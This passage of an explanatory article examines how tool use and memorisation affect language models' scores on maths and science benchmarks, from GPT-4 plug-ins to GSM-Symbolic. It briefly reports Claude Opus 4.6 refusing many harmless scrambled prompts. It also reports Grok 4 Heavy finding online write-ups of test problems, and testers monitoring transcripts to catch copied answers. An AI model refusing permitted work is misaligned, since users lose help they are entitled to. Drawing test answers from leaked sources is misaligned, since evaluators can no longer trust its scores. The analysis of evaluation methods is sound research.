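GPT-4 often worked without the tool even when using it would have been more reliable. In one problem, Joe opens a bank account with $1,000 at 5% interest and adds $500 every year, while Jim opens one with $900 at 10% and adds nothing. The question is when Jim will have more money than Joe. The answer, 53 years, can be computed with a few lines of code that update both balances year by year.

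GPT-4 had Code Interpreter available but wrote no program. It listed the balances in its answer, included only one of Joe's yearly payments, and reached 2005 balances of $1,823.26 for Joe and $1,449.46 for Jim. It nevertheless concluded that Jim had overtaken Joe. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha gave the correct answer.

GPT-4 was sometimes right to work without the tool. Asked whether any point on the Nile is exactly 8,562 miles from a mosque in Cairo, it made six calls to Wolfram Alpha but did not get the geographical data it requested. It then reasoned that the river flows through Cairo and is only about 4,135 miles long, so no point on it could be that far away.

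### An open problem in coding theory

Davis and Aaronson removed the question about 100-bit strings that differ in at least 40 places once they discovered that it was an open problem, so it is not among the 105. Engineers use sets of such strings, called codes, to send messages over noisy connections. If the strings differ in enough places, a receiver can still recognise the intended one after some of its bits have changed.

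GPT-4's answer, 56, was the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in textbooks. The argument behind it is simple. Choose any string and cross out every string that differs from it in 39 places or fewer. Choose one of the remaining strings and do the same, continuing until none are left. Each choice crosses out at most

V = C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,39)

strings, where C(100,i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings in total, so the process must allow at least 2¹⁰⁰/V choices. This ratio is between 56 and 57, and Davis and Aaronson give the bound as 56.

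The argument proves that a code of this size exists but doesn't rule out larger ones. Davis and Aaronson note that it is not hard to reach 128. One way is to join two well-known Reed–Muller codes. The first has 128 strings of 64 bits, any two of which differ in at least 32 places. The second has 65,536 strings of 32 bits, any two of which differ in at least 8 places. Attaching a different string from the second code to each string in the first produces 128 strings of 96 bits, any two of which differ in at least 40 places. Adding four zeros to the end of each brings the length to 100.

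GPT-4 explained and calculated the lower bound correctly, but only the version with Wolfram Alpha added that the true maximum might be slightly larger. GPT-4 had retrieved a method and applied it to new numbers without checking whether a lower bound answered the question.

The maximum in this problem is unknown, and 56 is the value given by one particular theorem, so it is unusually easy to see that GPT-4 retrieved its answer. Joining the two Reed–Muller codes, a modest recombination, would have more than doubled that answer. However, a student who knew only the theorem might also have stopped at 56, and one problem is not enough to show that GPT-4 was incapable of going further.

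### The same problems given to o1-preview

Davis repeated the test in September 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1-preview. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, he compares the model's performance to that of a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator.

Davis does not mention whether o1-preview had any tools, but at its launch the model could not browse the web or run programs in ChatGPT. One of its mistakes is consistent with its having had no such access. When Davis asked how many total lunar eclipses there were between Jules Verne's death and the first Moon landing, o1-preview listed dates and attributed them to a NASA web page, but they bore no relation to the dates on NASA's list.

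Without a calculator, o1-preview scored 24 on the Arbitrary Numerical problems, where GPT-4 had scored 8.25 with Wolfram Alpha and 10 with Code Interpreter. This makes sense if most of GPT-4's failures were errors in setting up the problem, because better setup would then help more than better arithmetic. The result also weakens Wolfram's 2023 argument that a language model needs an outside system for reliable calculation, at least for problems of this size.

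The model's most interesting success was on 12 questions that name three cities in the Western Hemisphere and ask whether the route through them runs clockwise or anticlockwise. A person would picture a map. o1-preview recalled the longitude x and latitude y of each city and used the "shoelace" formula for the area of a triangle:

A = ½[(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₁ − x₁y₃)].

The result is positive if the corners run anticlockwise and negative if they run clockwise. For Caracas (−66.9, 10.5), Amarillo in Texas (−101.8, 35.2) and Quebec (−71.2, 46.8), A is about −580, so the route is clockwise.

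Davis could not tell whether the model had found this procedure in its training data or put it together from others, and thought it would be very hard to find out. The formula is standard. Using it on latitudes and longitudes to find a direction of travel is less common, but somebody may well have written it down. The procedure is therefore either a recalled method or a recombination, the two middle levels of the scale from recall to a new idea.

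Davis suggested a further test, a route from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth. The formula treats the Earth as a flat map cut along the 180-degree meridian, in the middle of the Pacific. It gives "clockwise" for this route, although the route is anticlockwise on a map centred on the Pacific. A model that understood why the formula works should notice the problem and move the cut. Davis did not run this test, because the route was not in the original set.

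Spatial reasoning remained the main weakness. o1-preview answered all four eclipse questions correctly for an astronaut on the near side of the Moon, then gave the same four answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the Moon itself blocks the view of the Earth. In a satellite problem, it ignored the Earth's rotation despite an explicit instruction to include it. It also failed to find that the wavelength was infinite, because it calculated the integral without accounting for the divergence at zero energy.

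### How reliable the scores are

Davis and Aaronson say their collection of problems is too small and haphazard to support statistical conclusions. They ran most problems only once per system, so chance affected individual results. On the seven questions about people living near lakes and other places, o1-preview got six right, and Davis points out that random guessing would do at least as well one time in 16. It missed the 1,000-mile question, which GPT-4 had answered correctly with a bad argument.

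Marking also involved judgement. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got full credit for a problem on the radioactive decay of radium even though its answer was too small by a factor of four, partly because it had noticed three stages of the decay that Davis had overlooked. Davis also did not mark o1-preview down for two slips. In one, it had a pendulum bob moving downwards when the cord was cut, although the bob should still have been rising, which changed the final distance from 2.36 metres to about 2.27. In the other, it was off by one in the bank account problem. Counting both as wrong would lower its Arbitrary Numerical score from 24 to 22.

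The 48 on the Calculation-Free set includes nine answers that Davis never collected. He ran only three of the 12 questions about cities and assumed that the shoelace method would work on the others, which is reasonable because none of the routes crosses the 180-degree meridian.

The 2023 test included hardly any runs of GPT-4 without plug-ins, so it cannot measure how much the tools helped. The few examples suggest that they sometimes did. On the chlorine problem, GPT-4 alone set up the equations correctly and found that the area of the triangle was √98, but wrote √96 in the next line. On a problem about the gravitational force between two metal shells, it had the right formulas but got 4.26 × 10⁻⁹ newtons, when the answer is about 3.45 × 10⁻⁵. It solved both problems with either plug-in. GPT-4 failed with and without tools on a harder geometrical problem, which asked for the area of a flat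 triangle with its corners at Buenos Aires, Cincinnati and Delhi.

The 2024 test may have been contaminated, since Davis and Aaronson had put the questions and answers online in August 2023. Davis doubted that this made much difference. The failures on the eclipse questions support him to some extent, because a model that had memorised the published answers should have got those questions right too. But it may have memorised only some of the answers.

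Davis and Aaronson's project page lists no run of the full set after o1-preview. Nobody can repeat the 2023 test exactly because OpenAI has withdrawn the plug-ins. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, since the answers have been public for more than three years.

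## The same model tested with and without tools

The direct way to measure how much a tool helps is to give one model the same problems with and without it. Davis and Aaronson did not attempt this, but other researchers have made many such comparisons since 2022, and in some of them the tool lowered the score.

### What a tool's gain measures

Suppose a model has to set up a calculation and then carry it out. Let f be the probability that it sets up the problem correctly, and e the probability that it then gets the calculation right by itself. Without a tool, it succeeds with probability f·e. With a tool, it must write a correct call, with probability q, and then use the result properly, with probability r, so it succeeds with probability f·q·r. Formulation errors lower f, and interface failures lower q or r.

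With the invented values f = 0.6, e = 0.5, q = 0.9 and r = 0.95, the model succeeds 30% of the time without the tool (0.6 × 0.5) and about 51% of the time with it (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95). If the model is bad at writing calls, so that q is only 0.4, its success rate with the tool falls to about 23%, which is lower than its rate without the tool.

The gain is f·(qr − e), so a tool helps only when qr is greater than e, and it helps less as the model gets better at calculating. It also cannot raise the success rate above f, which is 60% here. A large gain is a sign that the model calculates badly without help. A small gain is harder to interpret, because the model may calculate well, call the tool badly or set up few problems correctly.

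The formula is only an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent. Problems that are hard to set up are often hard to calculate too, and a model may choose a different method when it has a tool. Models also don't always use tools as the formula assumes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes models that work out an answer in text and call a tool only to confirm it. It also describes an interface failure in which the model writes a program that doesn't print the final value, so it gets nothing back.

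### Early tests with Python and Wolfram

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) asked Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to answer word problems by writing Python programs, which an interpreter ran. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Codex solved 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought and 72.0% with programs.

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy with a chain of thought fell to 23.1%, but accuracy with programs was still 61.2%.

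If f was the same for both methods, it must have been at least 0.612 on the harder version, so e was at most 0.231/0.612, or about 0.38. On the original questions, e must have been at least 0.656. The large numbers therefore mainly harmed the calculation. The written working also supports this, since Codex wrote nearly identical steps for the small and the large numbers in 16 of the 25 cases that Gao and colleagues examined.

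They also asked Codex to write the programs and predict their output itself, and it solved only 23.2% of the original problems. The benefit therefore came from running the code. Replacing variable names such as "money_left" with single letters also lowered accuracy, from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for a chain of thought in the same test. Python runs both versions identically, so the model must have made the extra mistakes while writing the programs. An older model that was weak at programming did better without Python, as the formula predicts for a low q.

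Tools had mixed effects on college science problems. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from ten textbooks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Python raised GPT-4's score from 30.4% to 43.2% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's from 39.5% to 28.5%. Asking for code in the Wolfram Language lowered Claude 2's score by 6.7 points and that of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, by 6.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models made syntax errors when translating their solutions into Wolfram's language.

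Davis and Aaronson, by contrast, found that GPT-4 did better with the Wolfram plug-in than without it. They point out that the *SciBench* test used its own prompts instead of the plug-in, which also accepted plain English. The value of q therefore depends on the interface as well as the model.

One *SciBench* example shows that a tool can also change f. The problem is to find the ratio of the energy a hot body gives off at a wavelength of 450 nanometres to that at 700. Without a tool, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula but miscalculated. When it also had to write Python, it put one of the wavelengths on the wrong side of the fraction and got about 10³³ instead of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Across the whole test, calculation errors fell from 14.5% to 6.2% of GPT-3.5's errors when it used tools, but it made more errors in turning solutions into code.

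### Competition mathematics

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven newer models with and without Python on 1,000 competition problems. They had a language model select problems for which Python would be useful but not sufficient. Each model decided when to call Python.

| Model | Correct without Python | Correct with Python | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
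| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | +0.3 |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | +12.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | +0.8 |

o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost equal without Python, but o4-mini gained 19 points from it and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost nothing. A model's score without tools is therefore a poor guide to how much a tool will help it.

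On easier competitions, the gap between scores with and without tools has nearly closed. The AIME is an American high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPT-5 scored 94.6% on the 2025 problems without tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, so tools could add at most 5.4 percentage points. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model working without tools or internet access also solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon* (2025).

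OpenAI warns against directly comparing AIME scores obtained with and without tools. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, recommends disregarding scores obtained with Python on the AIME and a similar competition, because their problems are meant to be solved by hand. It gives the example of the last problem on a 2025 AIME paper, which asks how many ordered triples of positive integers (a, b, c), none larger than 3⁶ = 729, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷ = 2,187.

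A short program can try all 387 million triples, but a person has to find some structure in the problem. Every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so the sum can be a multiple of 9 only if all three numbers are multiples of 3 or exactly one is. Repeating this kind of argument with higher powers of 3 gives 531,441 triples in the first case and 354,294 in the second, for a total of 885,735.

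A model with Python can set up this problem by restating the question as a loop, which takes almost no number theory, while a model without it has to find the argument about remainders. The value of f therefore measures a different skill with the tool than without it. When Epoch AI published its report, no model had solved the problem without tools.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. Its scores usually involve tool use. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lets the model run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each and use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem.

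OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% in September 2026, which corresponds to 40 out of 41 problems. OpenAI gives no score without tools, so it is unclear how much the model relied on them. But a calculating tool can only help with problems that the model has set up correctly, so GPT-6 Astra must have put almost every problem in a form that it could solve with a program.

In the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 Pro had solved only 13% of the Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It also had Python, so Python access does not explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, far too few to account for the difference. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the 2025 test and their solutions. But GPT-6 Astra apparently missed only one problem, so it must also have solved nearly all of those that Epoch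 AI had withheld.

Setting up a problem at this level can involve many steps. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem whose solution takes seven steps, each with its own mathematical idea, and analysed 11 attempts at it by AI systems. Only one reached the right answer, although together they covered most of the solution. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a success rate of 1 in 11 would mean that each step succeeded about 71% of the time (0.71⁷ ≈ 0.09). At 95% per step, the overall success rate would be about 70%. Small improvements in finding the right ideas can therefore raise a score a lot, even with the same tool.

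### Humanity's Last Exam and web search

Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, including mathematics. Models still score higher on it with tools, which usually include web search. Two pages titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, one from There's AI For That and one from AI Stats, compile the companies' own scores for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's lower score is labelled "CoT" (chain of thought), which normally means that the model had no tools. A separate page of notes, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, gives the scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and a reader lists those for its successor, Mythos 5, in the online discussion *System Card*.

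| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |

These gains are smaller than the recent progress without tools. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 24.8% in 2025, according to Vellum's *GPT-5 Benchmarks*, and Mythos 5 scored more than twice that in June 2026.

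The gains also can't be attributed to better calculation, because most of the questions are not mathematical and Mythos Preview could search the web and open pages as well as run code. It could also condense its earlier work whenever its text grew too long, which let it continue for up to three million tokens.

Web search differs from a calculating tool because it can return the answer itself. Suppose that a search finds the published answer with probability a, and that the model otherwise has to solve the problem with a calculating tool. Its chance of success is then

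a + (1 − a)·f·q·r.

Even a model that could not set up any of the problems would succeed with probability a. A Python interpreter without internet access cannot do this, but Wolfram Alpha can for some questions, using its stored data.

Epoch AI found that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's 2025 model, searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve. For the test of Mythos Preview with tools, the testers blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Opus 4.6 then read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer online, and the testers marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions block known websites and catch obvious copying, but they could miss an unfamiliar page that states the same fact in other words.

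A search can also supply a theorem that the model still has to apply. Epoch AI allows this on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look up papers too. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in ChatGPT, where it could search the web and run code, and six in Epoch AI's usual set-up, which is built around Python. The two sets included eight different problems between them. Search produced no visible gain, but with so few solutions a modest effect would be easy to miss.

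### Solutions too long to write out

Python may also let a model use methods that would be impractical in text. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue this by comparing the number of tokens each method takes. A program that checks every number from 1 to N needs only a few dozen tokens, however large N is, but writing out each check takes tokens in proportion to N. For any token limit, the written checks will therefore exceed it at some problem size where the program still fits. The AIME problem has 387 million triples, so even at one token each, listing them would take nearly 400 times the limit for FrontierMath. Researchers have made a similar point about puzzle tests by letting models write code instead of listing every move.

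The argument depends on Lin and Xu's definition of a strategy, under which two solutions share a strategy only if they use the same core algorithm. Their theorem therefore rules out checking all the triples in text, but not solving the problem in text by another method, such as the argument about remainders, which takes less than a page. The token limit is decisive only when a problem has no short solution or the model cannot find one.

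Lin and Xu also assume that the program stays short as the problem grows. One of their examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which Python can solve with a single command. But the system has a million coefficients. Unless they come from a file or follow a simple rule, the model has to type them in, which alone could exceed the limit. The theorem also shows only that the model could write a suitable program, not how often it would.

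A second theorem concerns a function whose outputs are random strings of m bits. A model that can call the function always gets the right string, while one that has to guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for 256 bits. Real functions of this type, such as the cryptographic function SHA-256, follow fixed rules that a model could in principle work through in text. With these functions, the difficulty is again the length and reliability of the working.

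To test the theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python. They then gave it 512 difficult competition problems, with up to 256 attempts at each and a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. The model with Python succeeded in 51.3% of single attempts, compared with 35.9% for the model without it. With 256 attempts, the model with Python solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 68.4% for the model without it. On 1.8% of the problems, only the model without Python succeeded.

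The model with Python had received extra reinforcement learning, while the other is labelled as plain Qwen3-8B, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Python. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which such training without tools raised success on the first attempt but not over many attempts, so training alone is a less likely explanation for the result at 256 attempts. A model with the same training but no Python would have been a better control.

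The model with Python also did about 9 points better on problems that depend mainly on abstract insight, as rated by another language model. Lin and Xu explain this with examples of the model testing conjectures and turning abstract questions into calculations. In one problem, a polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, make this possible. The model set x = a/(a + b) and derived the equation

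m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

It then wrote a program that looked for a solution between x = 0 and x = 1 for each of the 10,000 pairs, and found 940 pairs that worked.

A short argument explains this number. The left side of the equation is nπ/6 at x = 0 and mπ/6 at x = 1, so it must pass through π if one of m and n is less than 6 and the other is greater. There are 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 such pairs, and a little more work rules out the rest. The model did real mathematics to derive the equation, but by using the program, it skipped the second half of the solution.

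Lin and Xu trained another version of the model to use Python earlier. The average number of Python calls per problem on the 2025 AIME rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### Numerical checks in place of an argument

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use the term "tool-induced myopia" for cases in which a model relies on a program's output where the solution needs an argument. In one of their examples, the numbers a, b, c and d are at least 0 and add up to 4, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of

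a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4).

With Python, the model tried several patterns and random values, found nothing below 2/3 and gave 2/3 as the minimum. The answer is correct, but a numerical search cannot prove that no smaller value exists.

A proof takes a few lines. The average of b³/2, b³/2 and 4 is at least their geometric mean, which is b². So b³ + 4 is at least 3b², and therefore a/(b³ + 4) is at least a/4 − ab/12. Adding the four such inequalities shows that the whole expression is at least 1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12. The two brackets add up to 4, so their product is at most 4, and the expression is at least 2/3. It equals 2/3 when a = b = 2 and c = d = 0, so this is the minimum. A proof checker such as Lean could verify this argument, but it would not accept the numerical search as a proof.

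Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took solutions with correct final answers and had GPT-5 judge whether each model made fewer errors with or without Python. For five of the seven models, it more often judged the solutions without Python to have fewer errors. They also measured the share of a reference solution's steps that were missing from each model's solution. This share rose with Python for all seven models, from an average of 46.2% to 48.8%. Arithmetic errors became less common, but unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions became more common for nearly all the models.

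The differences were modest, and the two models whose accuracy improved most with Python do not fit the pattern well. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with Python 58.6% of the time for Claude Opus 4 and 50.9% for o4-mini. Its strongest preference for solutions written without Python, also 58.6%, was for GPT-4.1-mini, which had become slightly less accurate with the tool. The results therefore don't show that larger gains in accuracy come with worse arguments.

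The measures have weaknesses too. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution counts as having missing steps if it takes a different route from the reference. They also found that solutions with more tool calls generally had weaker arguments, but harder problems may cause both. They read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as high-risk and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. The rate among all solutions is probably much lower.

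Some of the effect seems to be a habit that developers can change. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred these solutions to the model's earlier ones with Python in 52.7% of comparisons, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. After the model was trained on pairs of better and worse solutions, the judge preferred its new solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%.

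## Altered problems and newly written ones

Testing a model without tools shows how well it calculates, but it may still be recalling the method from memory. Researchers check for this by altering a problem that was probably in its training data or by writing a new one. When the numbers in a problem change, the model can still solve it with a general method, but not by repeating a remembered answer.

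### One problem in three versions

The last version below of a school problem about kiwis is from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The first version leaves out the irrelevant clause, and the second leaves out the clause and changes the numbers.

| Version | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many has he? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
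| New numbers | The same, with 37 on Friday and 65 on Saturday | 37 + 65 + 74 = 176 |
| Irrelevant clause | The plain version, except that five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small | 190 |

A model that had stored the procedure, three times Friday's number plus Saturday's, would pass the second version, but one that had stored only "190" would fail it. In the third version, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Neither had retrieved a finished answer, but both may have reproduced a pattern from school problems, which often mention a few odd items so that students will subtract them.

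A model that gets an altered problem wrong may not have been relying on memory, because new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as they did for Codex in Gao and colleagues' test with large numbers. A right answer shows that the model has a method that works on the new problem, but it could have learned that method from thousands of similar problems.

### Unusual number bases and 1,205 new school problems

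In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic instead of the numbers. They gave GPT-4 and other models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again. The base-10 answer, 89, is not even a valid number in base 9, which has no digit 9.

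GPT-4 added almost perfectly in base 10 and clearly worse in the other bases. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. To check that the models understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked which number follows another in the given base, and GPT-4 usually answered correctly. The procedure for adding is the same in every base, so if a model had learned it in a fully general form, its accuracy should not depend on how common the base is. But GPT-4 was often right in the rare bases too, which a store of base-10 sums cannot explain. People also make more mistakes in base 9, though they can usually correct them with enough time.

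Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI took the other approach by having people write 1,205 new school problems, called GSM1k. The writers worked without language models and matched the difficulty of GSM8K, the older public set. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems private so they would not enter training data. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so memory of GSM8K had inflated their scores but did not account for most of their success.

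### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, built their test by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates. A program then filled in new names and numbers, 50 times per template, to make 5,000 questions. They gave these to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

They also made longer versions. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A further clause gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, which reduces it to $18. A separate set, GSM-NoOp, contains irrelevant clauses like the one about small kiwis.

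| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One more relevant clause | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in a problem lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models of 2024 could not reason logically and instead imitated steps seen in training.

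The longer versions are weak evidence for this hypothesis because they are harder, and a system that derived every answer but sometimes made mistakes would also do worse on them. The results for o1-preview also fit the hypothesis poorly, since adding two relevant clauses to the problems did not lower its score.

The irrelevant clauses are better evidence because they leave the solution unchanged. One problem gives today's prices for erasers, notebooks and paper, then adds that everything was 10% cheaper last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview applied the discount and answered $261.90. Worked examples did not reliably help. Several models scored about the same on the version with the irrelevant clause when given eight solved variants of the same question.

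### How much of the drop was chance

The effect of new names and numbers is much less certain than the table suggests. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average score on their 50 altered sets with the score on the 100 originals as though that score were exact. Nearly every drop was statistically significant on that basis. Ivanova and colleagues objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the score on the originals is uncertain too.

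Phi-3-mini shows how much this matters. Its drop was 4.3 points. The average over the 50 altered sets has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of only about 0.4 points, so the drop looks ten times larger than chance would produce. But a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

By that standard, the drop is an ordinary fluctuation. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but reject those assumptions and see little value in extensive statistical testing here.

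They also pointed out that Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the altered sets were more than 12 points apart, and argued that the scores of a pupil who understood the problems would not vary like this. However, if a system had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma's standard deviation was 3.0. The variation therefore adds little to the fact that Gemma got a fifth of the questions wrong.

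Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) carried out a more thorough re-analysis in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly in only 8 of the 20. Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had described the range of numbers as similar, Długosz and colleagues found that the altered questions contain larger numbers than the originals. When they allowed for this, the effect remained significant in only four of the eight models.

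They then changed the prompts to find out why those eight models did worse. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write Python, so it was probably making arithmetic mistakes. Gemma 2B stopped losing accuracy when it had to list the given quantities before solving, which suggests it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they found was patterns learned in training.

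A drop that is not significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small effect. In the original study, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the altered ones. Although that looks like more than chance, all the models answered the same 100 originals, and the smaller numbers in those questions could have helped every one of them. Długosz and colleagues tested only models from that study with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

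### Newer models on the same questions

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from Anthropic, on 1,000 of the altered questions and their originals. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. For 18 questions it solved only the original, and for 5 it solved only the altered version.

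Writing Python did not make Haiku more robust. With a single program per question, it scored 97.2% on the originals and 95.5% on the altered versions, and it answered 31 questions correctly in the original but not in the altered version. The difference between the methods could easily be chance, especially since there are only 100 originals, each appearing about ten times. A template about corn and cannoli accounts for up to 9 of the 31. In it, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than he has just bought or than he now owns.

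In another case, the altered version was easier. In the original, a man writes two five-page letters a week to each of three pen pals, at six minutes a page, which takes three hours. When Haiku wrote and ran code one step at a time, it answered six hours on all eight copies of the original, apparently because it also counted the letters he received, but it got only three of the eight altered versions wrong. Memory of the right answer evidently did not prevent this formulation error.

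*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 test of the irrelevant clauses on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o. Apple had not released its own set, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, of which 945 were usable. With all 945, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and found only 117 to be truly irrelevant. With those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

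In one rejected clause, a reviewer later changes three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. An accepted clause offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller purchase. The test included the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so progress since then cannot explain why its losses disappeared. Most of the original effect may have come from models treating unclear information as relevant, as people might if they assume that everything in a school problem is there for a reason.

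A weakness of that reading is that a language model chose the 117 clauses and may have kept those that language models find easy to dismiss. When Claude Opus did the same job, it agreed only modestly with GPT-5.5, and the two accepted very different shares, 12% and 36%, although the losses vanished with either selection. It is also hard to excuse the kiwi problem as ambiguous, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

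School problems are now too easy to separate the strongest models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) instead used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and scrambled the text without changing the mathematics. They did this in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or alternating its words with those of a second problem. Each prompt explained how to undo the scrambling.

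GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well with most of the scrambling. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. The open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some kinds of scrambling. A model that relied on recognising the familiar wording should fail on these prompts, but so should one that cannot unscramble text reliably or runs out of tokens. Golikov and colleagues limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong.

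To separate the two explanations, they also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last answer. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters still did worse on that problem than when they were given it alone. Its wording was unchanged, so the drop cannot be due to a failure to recognize the problem. Working through the earlier problems seems to interfere with work on the last one, so a model can have a sound method and still fail to carry it out.

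### When the old answer comes back

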